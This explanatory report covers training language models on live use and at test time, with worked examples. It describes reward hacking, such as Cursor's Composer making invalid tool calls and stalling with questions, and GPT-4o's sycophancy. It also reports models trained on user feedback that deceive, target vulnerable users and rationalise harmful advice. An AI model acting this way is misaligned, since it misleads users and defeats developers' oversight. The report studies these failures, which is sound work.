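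$$J_\beta = \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

where $R$ is an attempt's score and a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the best attempts. Suppose a cautious model always scores 1, and a bold one scores 0.5 nine times out of ten and 2 the tenth time. The bold model's average is only 0.65. With $\beta = 5$, though, $J_\beta$ is 5 for the cautious model and about 7.7 for the bold one, so training favours boldness.

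Two of the problems in the table below concern GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics chips. The goal in the other three is to find a mathematical object that proves a tighter bound on a constant.

| Problem | Best earlier result | Best of 25,600 independent attempts, no training | TTT-Discover (training and reuse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
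| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| TriMul kernel, Nvidia H100 chip (microseconds) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA-Decode kernel, AMD MI300X chip, first of three machines (microseconds) | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

TTT-Discover beat repeated sampling on all five problems and set new records on three of them. The difference was small for the Erdős problem, where sampling alone had already beaten the previous record, but TTT-Discover's TriMul kernel ran more than four times as fast as the best attempt without training.

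Some of the gain probably comes from reusing earlier solutions. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran OpenEvolve, a search program that builds on earlier solutions but never trains the model, with the same model and number of attempts. On the two autocorrelation inequalities, it achieved about 40% of TTT-Discover's improvement over independent attempts, but on the Erdős problem it did worse than independent attempts. Many of OpenEvolve's answers were cut off because its prompts grew too long, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of reuse and training either. *CURIO* (2026), which uses TTT-Discover as a baseline, describes training the model and searching with a fixed one as complementary.

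For MLA-Decode, the researchers trained on a proxy. The kernel had to be fast on AMD's MI300X, but they couldn't rent enough of those chips, so they timed it on Nvidia's H200 during training and hoped the speed would carry over. Their kernel did not beat the best human entry by a statistically significant margin on any of the three machines. The change of chip may not be the reason, because the TriMul kernels trained on the H100 also set a record on the MI300X.

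Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that their problems have no separate deployment phase. The product is the kernel or the bound, and nobody has to use the trained model again. The model therefore faces no shift between training and deployment, although the kernel will still run on new inputs.

### Replacing the checker with a vote

Most questions have no exact checker like Lean, which verifies formal proofs. Developers can instead train another model to judge the answers, as the AI company MiniMax did for proofs written in ordinary language. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports scores above the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Developers can also use the model's own answers to decide which answers to reward.

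In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach. For each test question, they sampled 64 answers from the model and treated the most common one as correct. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way on the questions from AIME 2024, a hard high-school contest, without using the answer key. Its accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, it rose from 46.7% to 83.4%, close to what the same model achieved when trained on the true answers.

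The vote works because a model's correct answers often match each other while its errors vary. Sometimes the errors match too. Suppose the right answer to a question is 12, and out of ten attempts three give 12, four make the same mistake and give 15, and the others give 7, 9 and 20. The vote selects 15, so the four attempts that gave it get a reward of 1 and the three correct ones get 0. If each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer, the share of attempts that give 15 grows from 40% to 57%, 73% and 84% over three rounds, while the share that give 12 falls from 30% to 8%. Because the model becomes more consistent as it gets worse, anyone who treats agreement as a sign of reliability will trust it more.

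*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and shows that checking answers with an external tool can overturn a wrong majority answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes this failure from bad luck in sampling, where the model's most probable answer is right but loses the vote. Sampling more answers makes bad luck rarer, but when the most probable answer is wrong, it makes that answer more likely to win.

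Zuo and colleagues found that the vote can be wrong on most questions and still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was right for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the individual rewards matched those based on the answer key. Suppose in the example that only two attempts say 15, one correctly says 12, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote still picks 15, but those seven attempts rightly get zero, so 70% of the rewards are correct.

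This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because every correct reward in the example is a zero for a wrong answer. The only positive rewards go to the two attempts that say 15, which is also wrong. The model can learn about the right answer only from other questions, where the vote was right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same 7-billion-parameter model fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, and the other models gained little. This may be partly because GPQA is multiple-choice, so wrong answers are spread over only a few options. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a vote discards every answer except the winner, including correct answers in the minority.

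### What a score means after training on the task

Part of TTRL's improvement may come from changes in how the model writes its answers rather than from better mathematics. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 into five levels of difficulty and trained a smaller model on each. Before training, the model solved 26% of the easiest problems and 22% of the hardest, a surprisingly small difference. Its answers to the easiest problems were also long, averaging about 2,300 tokens (word fragments) with a limit of 3,072. After training, it solved 71% of the easiest problems, and its answers averaged 624 tokens. It probably already knew how to solve many of these problems and mainly learned to finish its answers in the expected form.

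In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found a similar effect when they compared models. They use "training on the test task" to mean preparing a model for the type of question on a test, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to its training data. This differs from leaking the test's own questions, and they don't consider it cheating.

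They compared 56 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models trained after November 2023 did better than older ones that had used the same amount of computation. To measure the gap, the researchers fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computation used in the model's original training, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above the guessing rate $r$, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is therefore the advantage of being new. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

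Then they gave every model the same extra training on each type of task, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' advantage shrank to half a percentage point on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This result could have another explanation, such as extra training that happens to suit older models, so the researchers tried to produce the gap themselves. They trained some copies of the older models on the tasks, and these scored about 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than untouched copies. They also tested models on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two formats. Newer models had no advantage when the researchers scored each possible answer by the probability the model assigned to it, but led by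 12 points when the researchers listed the same answers as options and asked the model to pick one. This means the newer models were better at multiple-choice tests but didn't necessarily know more.

This is mostly good news for training on the target task, since a modest amount of task data produced large gains. If the company's assistant will mainly answer multiple-choice questions, a 7-point advantage on them is real. But the score is weaker evidence of how well the model will do at anything else. A company choosing between two base models by their MMLU scores could easily pick the one that had been trained on the format, and then find that the two perform equally well after training on its own support tickets. Similarly, when developers train for a test that they use as a sample of some wider ability, they need other tests to find out whether the wider ability has improved.

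### What an exact checker leaves out

At $500 a question, training separately on each of the support company's 20,000 monthly conversations would cost $10 million a month. Per-problem training makes sense for a record-breaking kernel that will run billions of times, or a theorem that mathematicians have wanted to prove for decades. For ordinary requests, developers have to train on a sample and rely on the model generalising to the rest.

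Checkers also differ in how much they check. Lean covers every case of a theorem, but programmers usually check code by running it on a limited set of tests. Suppose the company wants a function that computes the last day of a 30-day refund period, and an AI system writes one that returns the same day of the next month. For a purchase on 10 June it correctly gives 10 July, but for one on 10 July it gives 10 August, which is a day late because July has 31 days. If every test uses a purchase from June or September, the wrong function passes.

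Harder problems make this worse. If one attempt in 100,000 solves a problem properly and one in 10,000 passes the tests without solving it, the developers should expect two or three false successes among 25,600 attempts, and probably no real one. Training then makes false successes more common, because they earn the same reward as real ones.

The TriMul kernels show a milder version of this problem. They save time by storing some intermediate values at 16-bit precision. The competition's organisers, who reviewed the code for Yuksekgonul and colleagues, confirmed that this was within the stated tolerances. But they warned that it could make calculations numerically unstable in full workloads, so the specification didn't cover everything users would want.

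Even Lean checks only that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. For example, the claim that $\tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ is always less than 1 is false, since the first three terms add up to about 1.08. But if the person translating it into Lean uses whole-number division, which rounds down, every term becomes 0 and the Lean statement is true. A system could easily prove that statement, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

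Such a slip matters much more in the target problem than in practice problems. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems for AlphaProof's general training. A bad translation is still a precise statement that the system can try to prove or disprove, so it provides practice. People translated the six Olympiad problems by hand. Developers who want exact checking on a large stream of real requests would have to trust an automatic translator instead, and Lean can't check whether a translation matches the original request.

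## What happens when developers train on live use?

Users can often tell whether an answer was good, and they show it by accepting the answer, complaining or asking again. Developers can collect these reactions and train on them. This online training is very close to the original proposal, because the inputs are real requests and nobody has to translate them into a formal language. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published accounts of training two of its models this way.

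### Training on accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab model guesses what a programmer will do next and shows the guess on screen. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept it. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, showing it earns on average

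$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code.

The training algorithm estimates which small change to the model's weights $\theta$ would raise the average reward fastest. Writing $s$ for the state of the programmer's code, $a$ for what the model does and $R$ for the reward, this direction is

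$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P,\ a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\; R(s,a)\,\big]$$

The average is taken over what the *current* model $\pi_\theta$ does, so the data have to be on-policy, meaning collected from that model. Suppose yesterday's version often suggested a line of code that programmers mostly rejected. Today's version has nearly stopped suggesting it and offers a different line instead. Yesterday's records contain thousands of reactions to the old line but none to the new one, so developers can't tell from them whether the new line is better.

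Cursor therefore has to release each version before it can collect the data for the next. In 2025 a cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, so it handled roughly 25 to 33 million between updates. Measured in decisions, that is a very long delay, but a bad suggestion only distracts a programmer for a moment.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers were therefore accepting about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they used to accept 30 out of every 100, they would now accept 30 out of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The model mostly learned when not to make a suggestion. This is useful, and it is what the reward was designed to teach, but it doesn't mean that the model became better at writing code.

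### How a coding agent gamed its reward

In March 2026 Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands for a programmer. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that Cursor can simulate the computer quite faithfully but finds the person giving instructions much harder to simulate. Training on real use removes the error that comes from simulating that person.

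Training on live use may also remove the shift that arises when a model detects that it is in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, said that the model can sometimes work out that it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks to earn more reward. A model that behaves differently in simulation practises the wrong behaviour there, however realistic the tasks are.

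In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests the new version to catch anything that has become worse, and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5 that compared versions on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the agent responded 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, but the measures are good, because a programmer who keeps an edit has probably found it useful.

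Composer also found ways to raise its reward without doing better work. It often has to call tools to do things like read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures didn't lower its reward.

This can happen even though a broken call never earns a positive reward. Suppose the agent attempts a hard task 99% of the time and makes a broken tool call the other 1%. Most of its attempts fail and receive negative rewards, so training makes attempts less likely. The probabilities have to add up to 100%, so broken calls become more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

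Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Tab likewise scores zero when it shows nothing, but this is deliberate, and a missing suggestion does little harm. An agent asked to change code is useless if it keeps asking questions instead. Cursor saw in its monitoring that the rate of edits was falling steeply, and changed the reward.

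Jackson and colleagues argue that real use makes reward hacking riskier but also easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users with work to do will notice that something is wrong. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is correct, but designing such a reward is most of the difficulty. Programmers could notice both of Composer's tricks because they were left without the edits they had asked for, but users are much less likely to object to a trick that pleases them.

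### Learning from what users write back

Chatbot users give less clear-cut feedback than programmers, who accept or reject Tab's suggestions as they work. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. Only 1.25% of the messages were praise, but in 26.5% of them, users tried their request again with a correction, clarification or other feedback.

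Jin and colleagues turned these second attempts into training data. For example, a customer might ask how to reset a router, get an answer and reply, "Which button? There are three." The model rewrites its first answer using that reply, and training makes the rewrite more probable than the original. For requests without a useful follow-up, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model picks the best and worst using a summary of what the user has liked in the past.

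They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on the rewrites and had another model compare Llama's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations held out of training. Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons before this training and 52.0% after it. In a small study, ten people preferred the answers Llama gave after training to those it gave before 72.6% of the time.

Much of this improvement doesn't depend on the users' feedback. In a control experiment, the model wrote new answers to the same requests without seeing its earlier answers or the feedback, and training on those raised the win rate to 46.3%. So about 14 of the 19.5 percentage points could be gained without feedback.

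The feedback was also very noisy. Without a filter, training on rewrites gained only 2.5 points in the user-based evaluation, compared with 23.4 points when the researchers used reward models to discard bad examples. Among other things, the filter removed any rewrite that scored below the original answer. Because the reward models determined which user feedback was kept, their errors also affected the training signal.

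The set-up was also less like live training than it might seem from the data. To avoid training on ChatGPT's outputs, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama, so the customer's question about the three buttons might follow a reply that never mentioned a button. The dataset was also fixed, so no user reacted to the model during training. Jin and colleagues didn't run a live loop, though they expect one to bring major gains.

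Training on conversations with 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount of data from only ten users. This is a point in favour of large deployments, which collect reactions from many kinds of people without extra effort.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

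The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own, but OpenAI thought that together they had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while users' ratings give the honest reply 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings have weight $w$ and the primary reward has weight $1-w$, the honest reply scores $1 - 0.4w$ and the flattering one $0.7 + 0.2w$. The honest reply scores higher as long as $w$ is below 0.5. Suppose three separate changes each add 0.2 to the effective weight of what users like. The honest reply still scores higher after any two of them, but the flattering one scores higher after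 all three, so developers who test the changes one at a time won't see the problem.

OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and the results were mostly good. Its standard evaluations showed no cause for concern, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it.

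The A/B tests could hardly have produced a different result, because they relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the model had been trained to earn. As with the invented warranty clauses at the support company, the inputs came from real use and the judges were actual users, but the ratings measured the wrong thing.

OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor's reward has an advantage here because whether an edit stays in the code depends partly on what the programmer discovers later, while a thumbs-up on personal advice records how the user felt on reading it.

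The ratings may have contributed less to the sycophancy than is usually claimed, because OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and neither account reports an experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI also said that users' stored memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases. This is consistent with the argument in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) that a deployed system's behaviour depends on its memory, tools and users as well as its weights.

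### Experiments on pleasing users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) described experiments that deliberately produced more extreme versions of the same behaviour. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of the paper's tests. In each round the model talked to users played by language models, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for especially good or bad conversations, and was trained on the results. The experiments covered four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 opening situations.

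| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for something harmful that the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Help with bookings | A booking that seemed, to the user, to have worked | To hide errors, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | A good experience after the user took the risk | To leave out the drawbacks |
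| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. The same thing happened with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

It isn't very surprising that a model learns to encourage harmful plans if every user rewards it for doing so. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and encouraged their harmful plans, but still gave everyone else appropriate advice. Training favours this policy because it gets more reward than any policy that treats the two groups alike.

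Developers who rely on average performance could miss this. If 2% of the support company's customers were vulnerable in this way, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 of theirs. The assistant could mistreat every one of them and still have a measured error rate of 2%, which many companies would accept. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, since the model trained with 2% of users vulnerable scored about the same as the original.

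Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety data into the training, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests. The second was to have another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, and in the booking setting it stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings. But the trained model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. This was much harder for the filtering model to detect as harmful.

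Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either. When the trained therapy model reasoned in a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

These experiments can't show how often real users would reward such behaviour, since the researchers designed the settings and the simulated users to reward it. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the risky-choice setting unrealistic. The experiments do show that a small minority of users can be enough for a model to learn the behaviour. The researchers also didn't test a fairly simple fix for the booking case, which is for the company to check its own records to see whether a booking went through instead of asking a customer who can't see them.

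### A release changes its own inputs

The formula behind Tab's training assumes that the distribution $P$ of code states $s$ doesn't depend on the model. But an accepted suggestion becomes part of the code, so the model's next inputs include its own earlier outputs. The support company's inputs also depend on its model, because customers learn what the assistant is good for and stop asking about the rest.

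Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining copes with this. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges a high interest rate because of it, and so makes the customer more likely to default. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears once a model with setting $\theta$ is in use. Retraining means choosing the setting that does best on the data the last one produced:

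$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,[\,\ell(z;\theta)\,]$$

Suppose $\theta$ is the amount of detail in the assistant's replies and $z$ is how much a customer values each extra unit of it. The loss is $\ell = \tfrac12\theta^2 - \theta z$, where the first term reflects the time it takes to read the detail. Customers who get detailed replies come to expect them, so the average $z$ is $1 + 0.25\,\theta$.

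Setting the slope of the average loss to zero gives $\theta_{t+1} = 1 + 0.25\,\theta_t$. Starting from $\theta_0 = 0$, repeated retraining gives 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and the values converge to $\tfrac43$ (about 1.33). Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable*, because retraining there changes nothing. The model is already the best one for the data it produces.

Three numbers decide whether this works in general:

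- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ is the most that the distribution can move when $\theta$ changes by one unit.
- The smoothness $\beta$ is the most that the slope of the loss can change when $\theta$ or the data change by one unit.
- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is the least curvature that the loss has anywhere.

If developers retrain from two different settings, the new settings are at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ times as far apart as the old ones. This is because each unit of change in the setting moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, and each unit of change in the data moves the best setting for it by at most $\beta/\gamma$. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, the distance shrinks every round, and retraining converges to a single stable point. In the example, $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, so each round removes three quarters of the remaining distance.

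The stable point isn't the best one. If the company takes into account that more detail makes customers value detail more, the average loss becomes

$$\tfrac12\theta^2 - \theta(1 + 0.25\,\theta) = 0.25\,\theta^2 - \theta$$

This is lowest at $\theta = 2$, where it equals −1, compared with about −0.89 at the stable point. Retraining will never settle at $\theta = 2$, because if the company tried that setting, the average $z$ would be 1.5 and the next round would reduce $\theta$ to 1.5.

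This also shows a weakness of regret as a measure. At $\theta = 1.33$ the company's regret is zero, because no other fixed setting would have done better on the data that actually arrived. Regret leaves out the better data that a different setting would have produced, while Christiano's $U_t$ includes such effects.

The gap is small if the data respond weakly. With a sensitivity of 0.05, retraining settles at about 1.05 and the best setting is about 1.11. With a sensitivity of 1.2, retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and keeps growing without limit. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a formula for the stable point of losses like this one. Here the formula gives −5, which makes no sense as an amount of detail, and retraining moves away from it anyway. The loss keeps falling as the replies grow longer, because customers' appetite for detail grows faster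 than the effort of reading, so a developer who watched only the loss would think that everything was going very well.

Retraining can also make a model alternate between predictions without settling on one. If an app predicts a traffic jam, drivers avoid the road and the jam never forms. After the app is retrained on data from the clear road, it predicts no jam, so the drivers come back. Perdomo and colleagues show a simple example of this kind in which retraining alternates between two predictions forever.

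The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the convergence guarantee no longer holds if the loss isn't strongly convex or smooth enough, or if the data are too sensitive to changes in the model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) cites examples in which gradient descent also diverges without these conditions. Neural networks don't have strongly convex losses, so the theorem doesn't cover Tab or Composer, though this doesn't mean that retraining them will go wrong. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But a customer who has learned which phrasing gets a refund will remember it after the company restores last month's assistant, so the same assistant can produce different data the second time.

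### Systems that gain by changing their users

In the last example, the company does better at $\theta = 2$ partly because it has made customers want more detail. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on what the company was trying to do. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies cases where changing the users is not an improvement. For example, a news site that scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks wants better predictions, but the recommender can also score well by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, or by making the remaining readers' tastes more uniform.

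An algorithm that looks only at its immediate score has no reason to do this, because changing the readers pays off later. Krueger and colleagues found that developers can give it a reason without meaning to. In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its present and previous choices:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
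| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should therefore defect every time, and agents trained with a plain learning algorithm almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning algorithms. It trains many copies of an agent and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Agents that happen to cooperate do better over several rounds, so the method tends to keep and copy them. With large populations, the agents often ended up cooperating, even though the reward hadn't changed. Cooperation in this test stands for giving up present reward to change one's future inputs, which the recommender wasn't supposed to do.

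On a simulated news site, the same method made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers shift faster. Krueger and colleagues built these shifts into the simulation, so the result shows how much the training method added to them. The extra shift appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones couldn't exploit the effect.

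A remedy called context swapping keeps moving each learner to a different copy of the environment, so that any changes a learner makes benefit another learner instead. This largely worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

A similar selection process occurs when a company releases several versions of an assistant to separate groups of customers and, after a few months, keeps the version with the best figures. Even if each version was trained only on the reaction to its latest reply, the comparison favours a version that has made its customers easier to please or has lost the difficult ones.

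### Which live data developers can use

Everything so far assumes that developers can train on whatever their systems encounter in use, but business customers often forbid this by contract. Suppose the support company sells its assistant to shops, which allow training on their conversations, and to banks, which don't. The assistant will get questions about frozen accounts that appear nowhere in its training data. As with the blood test, reweighting the data can't fix this. The developers would have to write practice questions or ask the banks for an exception.

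Privacy has a similar effect within a single customer's data. Conversations with a support assistant contain names, addresses and sometimes medical details. If the company drops every conversation with sensitive details, it will lose a disproportionate number of billing disputes and complaints, which are among the harder conversations. Methods that learn about individual users add to the problem. Jin and colleagues relied on user summaries, which are personal profiles, and list privacy-preserving personalisation among the open problems.

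Useful feedback can also take too long to arrive. Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents work on their own for longer, feedback will come less often but will concern a finished piece of work. For the support company, the best evidence about a suggested repair is whether the router still works a month later. If the company released a new version every five hours, that evidence would arrive about 144 versions later and would no longer be on-policy. To train on-policy, the company would have to rely on quick reactions to the current version. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction has the same problem.

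The EU's AI Act also regulates high-risk systems that keep learning after release, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires their developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. A lender runs this risk whenever it retrains on its own loans, because it learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid, but not whether the rejected ones would have. If its first model wrongly rejects everyone from a certain district, the new data will contain no borrowers from there, and retraining on those data won't correct the mistake. To correct it, the lender would have to approve some applicants from that district despite the model's rejections and accept the losses if they default.

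## Does a learned reward model bring the shift back?

The support company's staff can't grade every reply the assistant writes in training, so a reward model trained on their judgements has to score the rest. The assistant can then practise on the questions customers are asking this week. But its replies change with every update. After enough training, the reward model is scoring replies unlike any the staff have judged, so the shift has moved from the assistant to the reward model.

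### How training finds the reward model's mistakes

The reward model gives each reply $y$ to a question $x$ a score $\hat r(x,y)$, and developers adjust it until the scores predict which of two replies people prefer:

$$P(y_A \text{ preferred to } y_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\hat r(x,y_B) - \hat r(x,y_A)}}$$

If one reply scores a point higher than another, the model predicts that 73% of people will prefer it.

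Suppose the supervisors like replies that apologise for the trouble. The old assistant rarely apologised more than twice, so the reward model learns that more apologies are better, which is true for almost all of its training data. About one in 1,000 of the old assistant's replies apologised in every sentence. Customers can't stand these replies, and their true quality is −1, but the reward model scores them 2. It scores all other replies correctly, and none of them gets more than 1.

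A single reply from the assistant has a 0.1% chance of being one of these excessive apologies. Developers can also use best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the assistant writes $n$ replies and the company sends the one with the highest score. The chance that a customer gets an excessive apology is then 1% with 10 samples, 14% with 147 and 63% with 1,000. Reinforcement learning can raise the chance further, until the assistant writes little else.

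A change in the replies that was unrelated to the scores might do much less harm, because reward models often generalise well. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested them on 69 distribution shifts. A model that learned to judge answers to Python programming instructions was 84% accurate on questions about US history. But reward models trained on ordinary instructions often failed when a prompt offered $100 for answering incorrectly. On 6 of the 15 hardest shifts, even the better training methods did about as well as guessing, or worse. Clymer and colleagues chose those shifts because they were difficult, so 6 out of 15 isn't a typical failure rate. But optimisation also selects for difficult cases, because an overrated reply gets more reward than an equally good one that the model scores correctly.

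### A frozen reward model in Atari games

This problem appeared in one of the experiments that established the method. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. While an agent practised, people compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned from the comparisons. The agent trained on the reward model's scores, and its new behaviour supplied the next clips.

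To find out which parts of the method mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The resulting reward model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising that part sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. A beginner at Pong loses most of its points, so the early clips probably showed many lost points and few won.

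In these tests, the comparisons came from the game's real score instead of from people, so human error can't explain the strange rallies. The comparisons were correct, but they covered the wrong behaviour.

### Laws of overoptimisation

Optimising against a fixed reward model usually improves true quality for a while and then makes it worse, even as the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) describes this decline as common in practice and notes that larger reward models and more data reduce it.

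Measuring the decline takes a huge number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, held out 10% for testing, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. Then they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

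They expressed the amount of optimisation as a distance from the starting policy $\pi_0$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new policy $\pi$ from it is

$$K = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

in units called nats. At 4 nats, a typical reply from the new policy is about $e^4 \approx 55$ times as probable as it was under the old one. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the true reward followed two simple curves:

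$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. $R$ measures the improvement over the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score.

For best-of-$n$ sampling, $K = \log n - (n-1)/n$, so each distance $d$ corresponds to a number of samples $n$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the slope of the first curve is $1 - 0.5d$, so the curve peaks at $d = 2$, where $K = 4$ nats.

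| Samples per question | Divergence (nats) | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
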